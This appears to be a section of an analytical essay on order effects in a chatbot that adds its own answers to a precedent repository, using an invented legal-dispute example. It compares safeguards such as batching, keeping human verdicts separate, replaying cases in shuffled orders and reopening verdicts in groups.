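In an invented example, a chatbot handles questions about legal disputes. It either answers in detail or refers the user to a lawyer, and it compares disputes only by the amount of money at stake. People have already judged six disputes, choosing a detailed answer for those involving $100, $200 and $300, and a referral for those involving $1,000, $1,100 and $1,200. For each new dispute, the chatbot retrieves the three closest stored cases, adopts the majority verdict and stores the dispute with that verdict.

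Suppose the chatbot receives three new disputes, over $500, $550 and $750. If it compares each one only with the six cases people decided, it answers the first two in detail and gives a referral for the third, because the two cases closest to $750 are $1,000 and $1,100. But if the $750 dispute arrives last, after the other two have been added to the repository, its three closest cases are $550, $500 and $1,000, and the chatbot answers in detail.

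| What happens | Verdict on $750 | Amount at which referrals begin |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot stores none of its answers | refer | about $650 |
| $750 arrives first or second | refer | about $750 |
| $750 arrives last | answer | about $825 |

With cases 4 and 6 on the line, a single stored neighbour was enough to change a verdict, but here people's verdicts on $1,000 and $1,100 outvote it. Retrieving more cases gives some protection, but only until enough of the chatbot's own answers accumulate nearby.

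Order affects the chatbot's decisions at three points, one of which is retrieval. The chatbot looks at only three cases, so each new case it stores can displace a human verdict from that set. When the $750 case arrives last, the chatbot no longer looks at the verdict on $1,100.

Another is storage, because the chatbot gives its own stored answers the same weight as people's verdicts. This distorts the result even when order doesn't affect the three new verdicts. In the second row of the table, every dispute gets its stand-alone verdict, yet referrals begin $100 higher than they would if the chatbot had stored nothing. A user with a $700 dispute gets a detailed answer instead of a referral, although no person has judged a new case.

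The last is the choice of which case people judge next. Suppose the managers ask people only about disputes that are more than $200 from every stored case, in keeping with Feng and colleagues' concern about questions without close precedents. If the disputes arrive in the order $500, $550, $750, each is within $200 of a stored case when it appears, so people judge none of them. If $750 comes first, it is $250 from the nearest case, so people judge it. Earlier cases therefore affect which later questions people judge, just as they affect which questions the higher court hears in Callander and Clark's model.

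Automatically generating variations of cases could speed this up. If the chatbot wrote three variations of each new dispute and gave them all the same verdict, every case it retrieved could come from a single early answer.

Chen and Zhang's result on binding precedents makes the problem harder to avoid, because their procedure improved accuracy in most groups only when the precedents determined the decision. In a self-extending repository, binding precedents would also pass on the effect of an early answer to later cases, because nobody could overrule the vote.

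### Judging cases in batches

One safeguard is to collect new cases in a batch, judge each against the repository as it stood at the start, and store all the verdicts at once. If the three disputes form one batch, the chatbot answers the first two in detail and refers the third, regardless of the order in which they arrived.

Batching delays the use of new verdicts as guidance. Users can still get an immediate answer, but that answer can't guide others until the batch closes, so coverage improves more slowly in the areas where the repository has few cases. Verdicts within a batch may also conflict, since each is decided independently, and someone has to reconcile them. Order also still matters between batches. If the $500 and $550 cases are in Monday's batch and the $750 case is in Tuesday's, the chatbot answers all three in detail.

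The available tests support batches only indirectly. Beisbart and colleagues' simulated agent considers a whole topic at once, so the order of cases can't affect it, but it never faces a second topic that builds on the first. Chen and Zhang in effect ran a single batch, because they judged all their test cases against one fixed collection. Neither result shows how large a batch needs to be.

### Keeping human verdicts apart

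A more direct remedy is to label each verdict as human or derived, and let only human verdicts serve as precedents. The chatbot could still save its own answers so that people can check them. In the example, it would refer every dispute above roughly $650 to people until they had judged more cases, and the order of users' questions would make no difference.

This requires more human judgments, but they need not be very expensive. Chen and Zhang paid each participant $15 to judge ten cases and aimed for three people per case, or $4.50 a case before bonuses and recruitment. At that rate, a thousand new cases would cost $4,500. Lawyers and doctors would charge much more. Users with unusual questions would have to rely on distant precedents until someone judged a closer case.

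Keeping human verdicts separate from derived ones also requires reviewers to judge cases independently. If they see the chatbot's answer before giving their own, some will simply approve it, and a derived verdict will enter the repository labeled as human. Managers can prevent this by hiding the answer, but then reviewing takes longer.

This safeguard has the most relevant evidence of the four. Chen and Zhang used only human verdicts as precedents, and their procedure beat written guidelines in four of five groups. So a repository can be useful without treating its own output as precedent. But they did not compare their repository with one that mixed human and derived verdicts, so their experiment can't show how much the separation helps.

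### Replaying the cases in other orders

The chatbot's managers can also restore the repository to the original human verdicts many times and run the same new cases through it in a new random order each time. They can then ask people to judge any case whose verdict changes between runs.

The $750 dispute gets a detailed answer in two of the six possible orders. If it originally got a referral, each replay in a random order has a one-in-three chance of revealing the order effect. Five replays would all miss it about 13% of the time, and ten would miss it less than 2% of the time. Detecting verdicts that change only in rare sequences would take many more replays.

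Replaying can take a lot of computation. With 10,000 new cases, 15 retrieved precedents for each and 20 replays, a model would have to make three million comparisons. Chen and Zhang's prompts would reduce that number considerably, because each contains only the new case, one past case and its verdict. The managers could save the model's response and reuse it whenever the same combination came up.

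Replaying cases in shuffled orders doesn't show which verdict is better, and it treats every difference between orders as accidental, even when the community has changed its mind. Chen and Zhang note that the norms of online communities shift as new members join. If a forum has become stricter over three years, its recent verdicts should perhaps count for more, and shuffling the dates would make a real change look like noise. Replays are more reliable over a period short enough that the norms probably stayed the same.

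*Who Gets the Kidney?* and the bracket experiment both used the basic technique, but neither involved a repository that stored its own verdicts. Chen and Zhang's only simulation varied the number of retrieved cases, not their order.

### Reopening verdicts in groups

Replays may show that a verdict the chatbot has used for months depended on the order of the cases. Reopening only that verdict often changes nothing. If the $750 dispute came last and the managers withdraw only its verdict, the closest cases are still the $550, $500 and $1,000 disputes, so the chatbot gives the same answer again. If they withdraw the $750 and $550 verdicts together, and judge both disputes before storing either verdict, the $750 dispute gets a referral.

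Choosing the group is difficult because it has to include the derived verdicts that the doubtful one relied on, as well as any that later relied on it. Chen and Zhang's procedure would help because it records which precedents supported each decision, a feature they recommend for auditing. In a large repository, though, a chain of these links could reach thousands of cases. Managers could limit the work by withdrawing only derived verdicts, which is another reason to label them. But reopening derived verdicts won't resolve conflicts between human ones.

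Neither Feng and colleagues nor Chen and Zhang tested reopening decided cases, and there is little occasion to do so when the collection is fixed. Part of the burden of reopening would fall on users, just as overruling a precedent can harm people who have planned around it. Someone who received detailed advice about a $750 dispute in March may already have acted on it by the time the chatbot starts sending people with identical disputes to a lawyer.
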